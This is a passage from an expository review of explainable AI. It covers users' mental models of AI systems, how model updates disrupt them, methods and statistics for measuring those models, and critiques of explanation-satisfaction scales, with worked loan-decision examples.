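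Someone can refute a user's belief only if they know or guess that the user holds it. Sometimes guessing is easy. The office staff had only four theories, so one leaflet could have dealt with all the false ones. When users could make many different mistakes, a leaflet refuting them all would be long and mostly irrelevant to any one reader. An interactive explainer could choose the refutation each user needs, but it would have to ask what they believe, because someone like the user who believed in the remote control is unlikely to mention it.

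### When the system changes

A mental model can also go wrong while its owner's beliefs stay the same. In another paper from 2019, on updates to AI systems, Bansal and colleagues showed that an update can make the AI more accurate and yet make the person and the AI together perform worse. They proposed a measure of how well an update preserves what users have learned to rely on:

compatibility = (cases that both versions get right) ÷ (cases that the old version got right)

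Marvin's game shows why this matters. Take the worker who knows which 20 rounds out of 100 to override, and so earns 320 cents. An update then makes Marvin right in 90 rounds, but all ten remaining errors fall among the 80 where she has learned to accept. If she carries on as before, she gains 4 cents on each of 70 correct recommendations and loses 16 on each of 10 wrong ones:

70 × 4 − 10 × 16 = 120 cents

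Her earnings fall by more than half although Marvin's accuracy has risen. The compatibility of this update is 70 ÷ 80 = 0.875. If the ten errors had fallen among the 20 rounds that she already overrides, compatibility would be 1 and she would still earn 320 cents. Telling her that Marvin is now 90% accurate would not help, because she needs to know where the new errors are. It might also encourage her to accept even more.

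Bansal and colleagues also proposed making updates more compatible by adding a penalty during training for cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. This can reduce accuracy somewhat. The compatibility measure also does not account for what a particular user has learned, since a case counts towards compatibility even if she never noticed that the old version got it right.

Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that an AI has been updated. In a second experiment, they told 354 people, halfway through the photograph task, that the AI was being updated. Its boxes were right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time in the first half, depending on the group, and 60% of the time for everyone in the second half. All three groups then agreed with the AI between 61% and 63% of the time. But every group heard the announcement, so the 40 new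 photographs alone may have been enough to change people's expectations. A drawback of resetting is that people give up what they knew about the old version even where it still applies.

Much less is known about chatbots. *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2024) points to a lack of research on the mental models people form of dialogue systems that carry out tasks for them, and on how a system's own adaptation affects those models. This gap matters for interactive explanation because an explainer that adapts to its user also changes. If it describes the bank's scoring differently on Tuesday because the officer seemed to understand more on Monday, she may think the scoring has changed.

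### How much adaptation the argument needs

The case for adaptive explanation depends mainly on differences between users. If people hold different beliefs, and those beliefs affect what they take from an explanation, then no fixed explanation suits everyone (step 4), even if nobody's beliefs change through use. The office study shows that users' beliefs differ, and the property study shows that beliefs affect what people take from an explanation, though the beliefs in that study were about prices.

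The evidence gives little support for an explainer that constantly tracks how the same person's mental model drifts. Most theories of the door display and average scores on the radio test changed little with use alone. But explanations can change what someone believes. Mueller and colleagues describe instruction and explanation as helping to shape the mental model, which then determines what further explanation the user needs. An explainer therefore has good reason to find out what a user believes before explaining, and to check again afterwards in case the explanation has failed or the user has taken it as support for their old theory.

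If users have learned different things about the old version of the system, an update gives it another reason to check what each user believes. Otherwise, the same notice will do for everyone. If the bank corrects the low scores for self-employed applicants, the officer who has been overriding them needs to know she should stop, while her colleague who accepts every score can carry on as before.

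## Measuring how well a mental model fits the system

To send each officer the right notice, the bank first has to find out what each of them believes. People's ratings of their own understanding are unreliable, so researchers have them express their beliefs in a form that can be checked, then compare those beliefs with the system or with an expert's account of it.

### Ways to find out what someone believes

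*Measures for explainable AI* lists eleven methods for doing this and gives the strengths and weaknesses of most of them. Seven could work with the bank's officers.

| Method | What the officer does | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | Talks while she reviews applications | Gives rich information | Transcripts take a long time to analyse |
| Retrospection | Explains her reasoning afterwards, perhaps while watching a replay | Works as a long interview or a short questionnaire | People overestimate how well they understand complex systems |
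| Self-explanation | Explains the system in her own words, as if teaching it | She learns by doing it | Answers take time to transcribe and analyse |
| Diagramming | Draws the system's parts and the links between them | Thorough, and can show any kind of link | Slow |
| Prediction | Says what the system will decide about new applicants | Quick | The researcher needs a good reason for the choice of test cases |
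| Spotting planted errors | Looks for mistakes in a faulty explanation | Helps her find her own oversimplifications | She may explain the mistakes away |
| ShadowBox Lite | Criticises an explanation, then compares her criticisms with an expert's | Quick | May reveal only part of what she believes |

Block and Ragan (2020) add in *Micro-entries* that people tend to stop talking when a task becomes difficult, so a think-aloud recording may have gaps where it would be most informative. Asking people to describe their reasoning afterwards avoids these gaps, but they soon forget or misremember it.

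ShadowBox Lite is the least familiar of these methods. In the example in *Measures for explainable AI*, a participant reads an explanation of a car's cruise control and lists what is right and wrong with it. One objection is that cruise control probably doesn't detect the engine speed. The explanation never claimed that it did. It described a unit that senses the rotation of the drive shaft and calculates the car's speed from that. The objection therefore reveals a misreading that might not have come up in an interview.

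### Scoring what people say

To turn a person's account into a number, researchers usually break it into propositions, which are simple statements that each link two or more concepts. The explanation of cruise control contains six, which could be listed as follows:

1. The drive shaft carries a magnet.
2. The control unit uses the magnet to detect the shaft's rotation.
3. The control unit calculates the car's speed.
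4. The control unit controls an electric motor.
5. The motor connects to the accelerator linkage.
6. The cruise control adjusts the engine speed until someone disengages it.

Suppose a driver makes five statements: that the unit calculates the car's speed, that it controls a motor, that the motor is connected to the accelerator, that the unit brakes on steep hills, and that it holds whatever speed the driver has set. The first three are on the expert's list, so

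completeness = 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5

soundness = 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6

The statement about braking is false because this system acts only on the accelerator. But cruise control does hold the speed the driver has set, and this may be the most useful thing to know about it. The driver loses a mark for that statement only because the expert left it off the list. Scored against the real system, the driver's soundness would be 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. Researchers who use an expert's list should therefore check each unlisted statement before counting it as false.

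The total they divide by also matters. *Measures for explainable AI* suggests calculating the percentage of propositions in the user's explanation that are also in the expert's, as a sign of completeness. Read literally, this divides by the user's five statements and so gives soundness. Reporting both soundness and completeness avoids the confusion. Subtracting wrong statements from right ones, as Kulesza and colleagues did in the music study, loses the distinction. The driver would score 3 − 2 = 1, the same as someone who made only one statement and got it right.

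Counting propositions can also miss errors in how a person connects them. In *How to Answer Why*, Schrills and Franke (2020) distinguish missing beliefs, irrelevant beliefs, and relevant beliefs that the person connects wrongly. They propose, but do not test, asking people to state a system's rules in if-then form. For an AI that diagnoses diabetes, a participant might choose "if blood glucose is above a certain level" and "the patient is tired", then say whether the combination makes the diagnosis more or less likely. The researcher would build the AI from known rules, and so could check each part of the answer and see which connection the person has wrong. The procedure suits systems built from explicit rules better than a neural network, whose behaviour may not reduce to a short list of rules.

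### Scoring predictions

A prediction task can be scored without an expert's account of the system, because the system's own output is the right answer. Its main difficulty is that people can score well without knowing how the system works. If the bank's AI approves 14 of 20 applicants, an officer who predicts approval every time will match it in 70% of cases.

Cohen's kappa, a statistic better known for measuring agreement between two people who classify the same material, corrects for this:

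κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement expected by chance depends on how often each side gives each answer. The AI approves 70% of applicants and the officer predicts approval for 100%, so by chance they would agree on 1 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.7 of the cases. That equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

A second officer makes these predictions:

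| | AI approves | AI refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Officer predicts approval | 12 | 2 |
| Officer predicts refusal | 2 | 4 |

She matches the AI in 16 of 20 cases, or 80%. She and the AI both approve 70% of applicants, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and

κ = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

The two officers' raw agreement differs by only ten points, although the first has shown no ability to tell one applicant from another. Kappa is still reliable only with a reasonable number of cases. Getting one more approval right would have raised the second officer's kappa to about 0.63. A simpler precaution is to test people on equal numbers of approvals and refusals, so that always giving the same answer scores only 50%.

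Both officers predicted the AI's decisions, but not whether those decisions would be right. To measure how well they know the AI's error boundary, a researcher would have to ask them which decisions are mistakes. And as Schrills and Franke point out, the number of correct predictions doesn't show which false belief caused the wrong ones.

### Rankings, and questions an explanation can't answer

Some researchers ask people which features matter most to a system and compare their answers with a ranking computed from the model. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) did this in a study of loan decisions with 11 features. Participants named their top three, and the study scored them with normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), a measure that comes from search engines. The feature with the largest SHAP contribution was worth 11 points, the next 10, and so on down to 1. In the common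 version of the formula, points count for less in lower positions:

DCG = r₁ + r₂ ÷ log₂3 + r₃ ÷ log₂4

nDCG = the user's DCG ÷ the DCG of a perfect answer

Here r₁ is the value of the feature the user put first, and so on. A perfect answer has a DCG of 11 + 10 ÷ 1.58 + 9 ÷ 2 ≈ 21.8, and so an nDCG of 1. An answer that names the right three features in reverse order has an nDCG of 0.95.

These scores are easy to overrate. Under this formula, picking three features at random would score about 0.59 on average, and even the three least important features would score at least 0.17. The measure also ignores direction, because it ranks features only by the size of their contributions. An officer who puts income first gets full marks for it even if they think a high income counts against applicants. *Iterative Feature Exclusion Ranking for Deep Tabular Learning* (2024) treats SHAP values as the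 ground truth when using nDCG to compare methods of ranking features, but SHAP is itself an explanation method, so agreement with its values is not quite the same as agreement with the system's behaviour.

All these measures reward people for giving an answer, but a question can also test whether they know when they don't have one. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people four types of explanation of models that predicted the risk of a disease. For each explanation, people judged one statement that it settled and one that it didn't, choosing from "true", "false" and "cannot infer from the explanation". For instance, a feature importance chart can't settle whether a higher body mass index would raise the predicted risk.

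Participants chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times out of eight on average, although it was the right answer four times. Counterfactual explanations misled them least, but even with these, only 39% recognised that the explanation didn't give enough information to answer. Participants did best on answerable questions when they used charts of the decision surface, which show how the prediction varies with two features (85% correct), but they were significantly worse at recognising the limits of these charts than those of counterfactuals. With feature importance and descriptions of the model's structure, people who read too much into the explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

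Asking both kinds of question matters because someone who always chose "cannot infer" would get every question about limits right and every other question wrong. These questions measure whether people know the scope of an explanation, not how well they understand the system.

### A study that combined three measures

Mertes, Karle and colleagues (2022), in *Alterfactual Explanations*, invented an AI that detected forged historical documents from their word count, the colour of the parchment and the year of creation. It followed fixed rules:

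- A document of 50 words or fewer was forged.
- A document of 51 to 150 words was forged if the parchment was light or medium.
- Every other document was authentic.

So the word count always mattered, the colour sometimes did, and the year never did.

Mertes and colleagues tested a new type of explanation, the "alterfactual", which changes the irrelevant features as much as possible while keeping the decision and its distance from the decision boundary the same. For a 40-word document on dark parchment from 150 BC, it would show a 40-word document on light parchment from AD 200 and report the same verdict. They compared alterfactuals, counterfactuals, both together and no explanation. The 113 participants predicted the AI's verdict on eight documents, then rated how far they agreed that each feature was relevant and filled in a satisfaction scale.

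The three measures gave different results. People who saw alterfactuals judged the features' relevance better than every other group, mainly because they understood the parchment better. But the groups did not differ significantly in prediction, and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three types of explanation. If Mertes and colleagues had used only the prediction task, they would have found no evidence that alterfactuals helped.

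Someone who thinks that only the word count matters will mispredict only some documents of 51 to 150 words, so the prediction task might have missed the difference if it included too few of those. Participants could also open the explanations while predicting, so they could have worked out some verdicts from them without having learned the rules.

Mertes and colleagues also moved everyone who never opened an explanation into the no-explanation group, which undid the random assignment and made the groups less comparable. The degrees of freedom they report imply that only 45 people remained in the other three groups combined. With so few people, the lack of a significant difference in prediction is weak evidence that there was none.

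### Why good predictions can hide wrong beliefs

Psychologists found disagreements like this long before explainable AI. *Measures for explainable AI* cites a 2002 study by St-Cyr and Burns in which people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict its behavior better. It also cites 1988 work by Berry and Broadbent, who found that people could control a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even mistaken understanding of it. Control can depend on habits that people can't describe and so can't put in a diagram.

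A much larger experiment shows another way for people to predict well with wrong beliefs. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts from Twitter, ranked by one of 25 algorithms. After some practice with feedback, people predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. They also described how they thought the algorithm worked, and two researchers rated each description from 0 (no match with the algorithm) to 3 (a complete match).

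On average, the two measures agreed. People whose descriptions fully matched the algorithm predicted 97.5% of the rankings correctly, compared with 55% for those whose descriptions didn't match at all and 50% for guessing. Prediction accuracy was 85% for algorithms that applied a single familiar idea much as a person would, and 54% for the rest. The first group included ranking by writing quality as judged by a large language model, so an algorithm can be predictable even if its inner workings are complex.

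But 8% of participants predicted at least 80% of the rankings even though their description of the algorithm matched it weakly or not at all. One participant, whose algorithm combined likes, retweets and views, scored 87% by putting the shorter post first. Two others, whose algorithm counted first-person pronouns, predicted the rankings almost perfectly by putting posts that were 15, 16 or 17 days old lower.

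These people had found features that happened to vary with the real ones. The test made this easier, because each pair contained one post that the algorithm ranked very high and one that it ranked very low. When the algorithm ranked posts by likes, ranking them by retweets would have given the same order in every pair Popowski and colleagues checked. However many such pairs a participant judged, the answers could not show whether the participant thought the algorithm used likes or retweets. Researchers would need posts with many likes and few retweets, or the reverse, to tell the two beliefs apart.

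Mistaking retweets for likes matters little to someone who only reads the feed. But Alex wants to raise a credit score, so a test of Alex's mental model should include cases in which only one feature changes.

Descriptions, by contrast, can be hard to prove wrong. Many participants listed features such as views, retweets and date without saying how the algorithm combined them. Naming some of these features may raise a propositional score or nDCG, but the list implies no definite prediction.

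*Measures for explainable AI* recommends using more than one method. To save effort, it suggests that researchers first examine the mental models of 10 to 12 representative users and, if good mental models go with good performance, measure only performance after that. Such a small sample could easily mislead them. If 8% of users predict well for the wrong reasons, as in Popowski's experiment, a random sample of 12 will include none of them about 37% of the time.

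### Measuring change

A single test after an explanation can't show whether the explanation changed anything. Schrills and Franke recommend comparing the fit of a person's mental model before and after. The first test may itself teach people something, though, so a second group should take both tests without the explanation:

effect of explanation = (after − before, with explanation) − (after − before, without it)

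If officers who receive an explanation improve from 50% to 70%, and officers who only take the test twice improve from 50% to 60%, the explanation accounts for 10 points of the gain. The second test needs new cases of similar difficulty, or it may only measure what they remember from the first.

Scoring answers only as right or wrong also misses changes in how strongly people believe something. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) studied how flattering chatbots affect beginners debugging machine-learning models. Participants rated their confidence in true and false statements before and after using the chatbot. A good mental model meant high confidence in the true statements and low confidence in the false ones. The statements were about the debugging task, not the chatbot, but researchers could write similar ones about any AI system. Repeating a test after some days, as Kulesza and colleagues did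 with the radio, also shows whether an improvement lasts.

*Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) tracked change more closely by scoring every decision. Forty-five people listened to short passages in French and saw a machine translation of each sentence. Before a separate AI used the translation to answer a question about the passage, participants could send any sentences to a "professional" for retranslation. Each question was worth 12 points, minus a share for every sentence sent. Participants lost 6 points if they missed an error that made the AI answer wrongly.

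Han and colleagues measured regret, which is the highest reward available minus the reward the person got. If one sentence out of four contains the crucial error, the possible results include:

| Sentences sent for retranslation | Reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only the faulty one | 9 | 0 |
| The faulty one and one other | 6 | 3 |
| All four | 0 | 9 |
| None | −6 | 15 |

Over 16 questions, average regret fell, which Han and colleagues take as a sign of improving mental models. But it rose among people with only basic French, who began sending more sentences to avoid the penalty. That could mean they had learned nothing about where the translator fails, or that they were sensibly cautious because they had trouble checking the translation. Regret measures decisions, which depend on people's willingness to take risks as well as their beliefs.

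None of these scores records the beliefs themselves as they change. To do that, Block and Ragan propose the micro-entry, a short dated note that a person writes while using a system. The system repeatedly prompts the person to describe what pattern they notice and how they would explain it. People can revise their earlier notes at any time, and the system keeps every version. Block and Ragan illustrate this with an imaginary user, Shelly, who examines what an image classifier has learned about the tench, a freshwater fish.

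| Minute | Entry | What Shelly notices | How she explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | She can't tell whether a tench is a person or a fish | The classifier responds to shapes like fingers and faces as well as eels |
| 15 | 4, revised | Tench seem to be fish | Similar classes are fish she knows, but this doesn't account for the fingers |
| 18 | 6 | The classifier is accurate on tench although its features look confused | It may be using something else in the photographs |
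| 20 | 6, revised | It does use something else | The photographs may show people holding up their catch |

An interview at the end might have recorded only the last explanation. The notes also show what puzzled Shelly and what she was looking at when she changed her mind. If researchers score each version against a list of correct findings, they can compare how quickly different people learn. But Block and Ragan had not tried the method on real users when they proposed it, and it produces a lot of text to analyse.

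### Asking people what they believe can change it

Asking users about their mental models can change those models, and asking often makes this problem worse. Block and Ragan repeat Norman's warning that people asked for a reason may feel obliged to give one even if they had none before. An officer who has never wondered why the system refuses so many students may invent a theory when a researcher asks, then act on it the next day. Questions can also interrupt someone who is about to discover something, and a written list of ideas may help people reason better than they would without it.

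*Measures for explainable AI* cites many studies in which people understood something better after explaining it to themselves. It also notes that people who overestimate their understanding can become more realistic when they have to spell it out. Self-explanation is therefore useful for teaching, but awkward as a measure because it can improve the mental model being measured. If officers who write micro-entries end up with better mental models than officers usually have, the improvement may come entirely from writing the entries and not from the interface they were testing. A researcher could check by asking a randomly chosen half of the officers to write entries and giving all of them the same prediction task at the end.

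This complicates the case for interactive explanation. Asking an officer what she believes before giving her an explanation might improve her understanding just by making her think, even if the explanation ignores her answer. To test whether adapting to her beliefs helps (step 5 of the argument), researchers should ask everyone the same question, then give some people an explanation that depends on their answer and others a fixed one.

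### Predicting what a language model will do

Researchers now commonly use prediction tasks to evaluate large language models' explanations of their own answers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see the input, output and explanation, then predict what the model would do if the input changed. Counterfactual simulation is harder to pass by copying the answer from the explanation.

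Many of these studies use another language model in place of a person, and their results conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations from every model it tested helped a predictor model anticipate answers to related questions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looked at mistakes and unusual behaviour on open-ended prompts. It found that ordinary explanations from two Qwen models helped none of the five predictor models that read them. Training the Qwen models to explain themselves helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the trained models were confident but often wrong about which changes would alter their behaviour.

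If the value of an explanation depends this much on which model is given it, a test with models can't show what people would learn. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested both models and people. Twenty-eight people saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to an altered version, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. When models made the predictions, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. The model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, on questions with two possible answers.

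People's scores also depended heavily on how Hong and Roth altered the questions. When the researchers changed a word such as "all" to "some", people predicted 82% of the answers correctly without any explanation, often by assuming that GPT-4 would answer as before. When the researchers reversed an assumption behind the question, people got 36% right without the explanation, which is worse than guessing, and 40% with it. Several participants noted that the explanation didn't cover the condition that had changed. Others were drawn to a plausible detail that was irrelevant to the new answer. Yet people's average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5 after they read the explanations.

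## Explanation satisfaction and why it is not understanding

Hong and Roth's participants felt surer after reading GPT-4's explanations, so a researcher who had asked them only how helpful the explanations were would probably have called the explanations a success. Much of the literature on explainable AI relies on questionnaires and interviews about users' satisfaction, according to a review cited in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025).

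Explanation satisfaction is the degree to which users feel they sufficiently understand the system being explained. Alex might read the feature importance chart, wrongly conclude that another loan would raise the score, and feel entirely satisfied. *Measures for explainable AI* acknowledges that people may report satisfaction even when their understanding is incomplete or wrong.

### Goodness and satisfaction

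Researchers can also judge an explanation's quality before any user has seen it. *Measures for explainable AI* calls this quality goodness and provides a checklist of seven yes-or-no questions for judging it, such as whether the explanation has enough detail and whether it shows how accurate the system is. People who did not build the system should fill in the checklist. For the bank's letter, that might be a team from another department. Alex would rate satisfaction later, after trying to use the letter.

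The two sets of questions are almost the same, and one question on the goodness checklist is whether the explanation is satisfying. But different people answer them, at different times. An outside team may approve a letter that is useless to Alex because it assumes knowledge Alex lacks.

Even experts' judgements of how good an explanation is depend on its purpose. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) wrote a deliberately bad explanation of cruise control, full of terms like "bidirectional screw-drive electric motor". *Measures for explainable AI*, a revision of that report, uses much the same account, with less jargon and fewer errors, as its example of an expert's explanation.

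### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

Hoffman and colleagues drew on psychological research to identify seven attributes of a satisfying explanation: understandability, a feeling of satisfaction, sufficient detail, completeness, usefulness, accuracy and trustworthiness. Their Explanation Satisfaction Scale turns these into eight statements, which say in substance:

1. From the explanation, I understand how the system works.
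2. The explanation is satisfying.
3. It has enough detail.
4. It seems complete.
5. It tells me how to use the system.
6. It is useful to my goals.
7. It shows me how accurate the system is.
8. It lets me judge when to trust the system and when not to.

Users rate each statement from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), with 3 as neutral, so totals run from 8 to 40.

The draft scale had a ninth statement, that the explanation contained irrelevant details. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a DARPA meeting of XAI researchers whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. Many found the ninth confusing because it was the only one a satisfied user would disagree with, so Hoffman and colleagues dropped it. This made the scale easier to answer, but someone who agrees with everything out of politeness now gets the top score.

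To check that the scale separated good explanations from bad ones, eight students and junior researchers used it to rate explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasting and directions on mobile phones. Experts had written the good versions. The researchers wrote the bad ones, which were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements. The good versions averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. An average of 42.75 is also impossible on a scale with a maximum of 40, so perhaps the raters used the nine-statement draft, which has a maximum of 45. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, but eight people's ratings of deliberately bad explanations are weak evidence for that.

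*Measures for explainable AI* lists only seven statements in its table, omitting the eighth, about when to trust the system. The article doesn't explain the omission where it presents the scale, and it still includes trustworthiness among the attributes. Omitting the statement reduces the maximum score to 35, so researchers need to report which version they used. It also removes the statement closest to the error boundary, which is what a loan officer most needs to know. Her disagreement with that statement would have been a useful warning, even though her agreement would not have proved that she could spot the system's mistakes.

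### Curiosity and causability

*Measures for explainable AI* also provides a curiosity checklist for people who have just asked for an explanation. They tick whichever of six reasons apply, such as wanting to know what the AI will do next or why it did not decide otherwise, or being surprised by what it did. The answers help designers choose what to explain. If Alex wants to know what would have happened with a different record, the bank should send the counterfactual or the ICE curves rather than the feature importance chart.

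The System Causability Scale, which Holzinger and colleagues published in 2020, adapts a widely used questionnaire about how easy a system is to use. Its ten items cover things like detail, completeness and whether explanations arrive in time. *Measures for explainable AI* points out that it mixes the goodness of explanations with users' satisfaction. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2024) credits the scale with covering users' engagement, which earlier scales had left out, but notes that it was validated only in one small medical study.

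### A scale for explanations over several turns

Wijekoon and colleagues designed their XEQ scale (for "XAI Experience Quality") to evaluate whole conversations. In one of their examples, a rejected loan applicant asks why, then what else would help next time, then how the lender calculated a risk marker, and finally how someone in a similar position got approved. Each answer might be satisfactory alone even if the conversation as a whole makes no progress.

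They began with 40 candidate items. Thirty-three came from existing instruments, including the goodness checklist and the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, and they wrote seven more about interaction. Merging items that overlapped left 32. Thirteen XAI experts then rated how relevant each item was, and Wijekoon and colleagues kept the 18 that at least ten of the experts considered relevant. All 13 agreed on only four items. The team assigned the 18 to four dimensions:

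| Dimension | What it covers | Items | Example, in substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | How far the experience develops knowledge or competence | 4 | I understand better how the AI works |
| Utility | How much it helps with the task | 6 | It helped me make better-informed decisions |
| Fulfilment | How far it achieves the aims of explanation | 5 | It answered everything I needed explained |
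| Engagement | The quality of the interaction | 3 | It progressed sensibly |

Users again answer on a five-point scale, so totals run from 18 to 90.

To test the scale, Wijekoon and colleagues showed 238 people a video of either a chatbot that recommended university courses or a website that handled welfare applications. Each had a good version and a deliberately poor one, in which the explanations lacked variety and did not suit the user's questions or level of knowledge. Participants imagined themselves as the user but could not ask anything, so they were rating someone else's conversation.

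Wijekoon and colleagues used Cronbach's alpha to measure how consistently people answered the different items. For a scale with M items,

α = (M ÷ (M − 1)) × (1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + s_M²) ÷ s²)

where s₁² is the variance of people's answers to the first item (a measure of how widely they spread), and so on, and s² is the variance of their total scores. Suppose three loan officers answer two items, and their answers are 1 and 1, 3 and 3, and 5 and 5. Each item has a variance of 4. The totals are 2, 6 and 10, with a variance of 16, so

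α = 2 × (1 − 8 ÷ 16) = 1

If answers to the two items were unrelated, high answers to one would often be paired with low answers to the other. The totals would then spread less, with a variance of 4 + 4 = 8, and alpha would be 0.

Researchers usually look for a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.7. The 18-item XEQ scale reached 0.956, and Hoffman and colleagues reported 0.86 for their eight-item Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Most of the difference comes from length, because alpha rises with the number of items. If the Explanation Satisfaction Scale had 18 items that were as closely related as its eight, its alpha would be about 0.93. A high alpha also doesn't show what the items measure, since 18 questions about whether people liked the chatbot could produce one just as high.

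Thirty-five of the students rated the chatbot again four weeks later. Their two scores had a correlation of 0.756, so the scores were reasonably stable for a questionnaire. The good experiences averaged 70.96 and the poor ones 57.97. Neutral answers to every item would give a score of 54, so even explanations the researchers designed to be poor scored slightly above neutral.

### What the XEQ scale can tell apart

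The four dimensions are hard to separate in practice. Wijekoon and colleagues ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that people tend to answer alike, and found one dominant factor related to all 18 items. Each item was also related to its intended dimension, but this is unsurprising when people answer nearly all the items alike. The reported results don't show whether four dimensions describe the answers better than one, so a slightly lower score for utility than for learning may not mean much.

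The scale separates good from poor experiences on average, but much less reliably for individuals. Wijekoon and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which version a person had watched from their 18 answers. It was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also report that the two average scores were 1.76 standard deviations apart. If so, a single cut-off on the total score should sort about 81% of people correctly. Their t-test implies a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations, which would sort about 66% correctly, much closer to the classifier's result. A company could use the scale to compare two designs across a hundred customers, but it would learn little from one customer's score.

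Users score higher on some items if they have a good opinion of the AI. These items cover whether they are confident about using it, whether the experience helped them build trust in it, and whether the information showed them that it performs well. Suppose an explanation teaches a loan officer that the bank's system scores self-employed applicants too low. Her mental model improves, but she may now disagree with all three statements. If she moves from strong agreement to strong disagreement on all three, her score falls by 12 points, almost the whole difference between the good and poor experiences. What she learned would raise her score on another item, about understanding the AI's reliability, but by at most four points.

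Item selection also weakened the scale's connection with interaction. The 32 candidates included statements that the user could adjust the level of detail, ask for more, and express everything they needed explained. All of these were dropped after the experts' ratings. The three remaining engagement items cover whether the explanations were consistent, prompt and sensibly ordered. The bank's printed letter could score well on all three, so a high score doesn't show that users could steer the explanation or that steering helped them.

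### The illusion of explanatory depth

Both scales ask people whether they understand how the AI works, and psychologists have good reason to doubt the answers. In 2002 Rozenblit and Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, people's belief that they understand how something works better than they do. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts, their participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Ratings fell once people had tried to explain. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as capital cities), film plots, or procedures (such as cooking pasta).

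One likely cause is that people mistake knowing a thing's parts for knowing how the parts work together. Alex can list the six features in the credit model and may feel that this is most of what there is to know. People may also answer an easier question than the one asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Someone who knows how to operate a device may therefore report knowing how it works. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale has one statement about how to use a system and another about how it works, and a user in a hurry could easily confuse the two.

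Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in users of explainable AI. Participants played private lenders who saw an AI's estimates of the risk that borrowers would default. The explanation was a table of 16 loan requests, with cells shaded according to their SHAP contributions. Participants could sort the table, draw new requests, and enter an imaginary borrower to see the predicted risk, so this was an interactive explanation. Forty people took part with a moderator watching over video and 107 took part online without one. They rated their understanding at each stage:

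| Stage | Average rating with a moderator (1–7) | Average rating online (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any explanation | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanation | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing how the AI worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After eight prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanation made the online participants feel that they understood more. After seeing their results, they rated their understanding lower than they had before receiving any explanation. They had answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, compared with 2.85 for the moderated group and 1.86 expected from guessing.

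Writing a description of how the AI worked significantly lowered ratings only in the moderated group. That group spent about 11 minutes on the description, while the online group spent less than seven. People who hurry through explaining a system to themselves may remain overconfident. The online group was also more confident in its predictions, although its errors were larger.

The fall in ratings probably overstates the illusion. Chromik and colleagues told participants that a rating of 4 meant understanding which features mattered more than others. Most of the prediction questions asked for the risk to within a band of about 20 percentage points, which requires more than knowing which features matter more. Someone could have accurately rated themselves 4, failed most of the questions, and then lowered the rating out of discouragement. Still, even though both groups could steer the explanation,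 they did so little better than guessing that their average ratings after exploring the table, 4.60 and 4.75, are hard to justify.

A conversational explainer might add to the problem. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI, and that such illusions will grow as answers become easier to get, but it offers no experiment on this. Some researchers also suspect that the illusion contributes to over-reliance.

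### Explanations that carry no information

In a 1978 experiment, Langer and colleagues found that people agreed to small requests when given a reason that contained no real information. Such reasons are called placebic. A placebic explanation of Alex's score might be that the system weighed all six features and reached 31. If this satisfies users as much as a real explanation, high satisfaction can't show that an explanation informs them.

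Shymanski and colleagues tested this with decisions about Social Security, the US public pension. People can start claiming between the ages of 62 and 70, and the best age depends on factors such as how long they will live and whether they are married. In three groups of 63, 189 people practised choosing the best age for ten imaginary individuals or couples. Everyone saw the correct answer after each choice. One group received nothing more, one also received a placebic explanation, and one also received an actionable explanation. For a person who should wait until 70, the placebic explanation was that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The actionable explanation was that this person will live a long time and so should claim later to increase the monthly payments.

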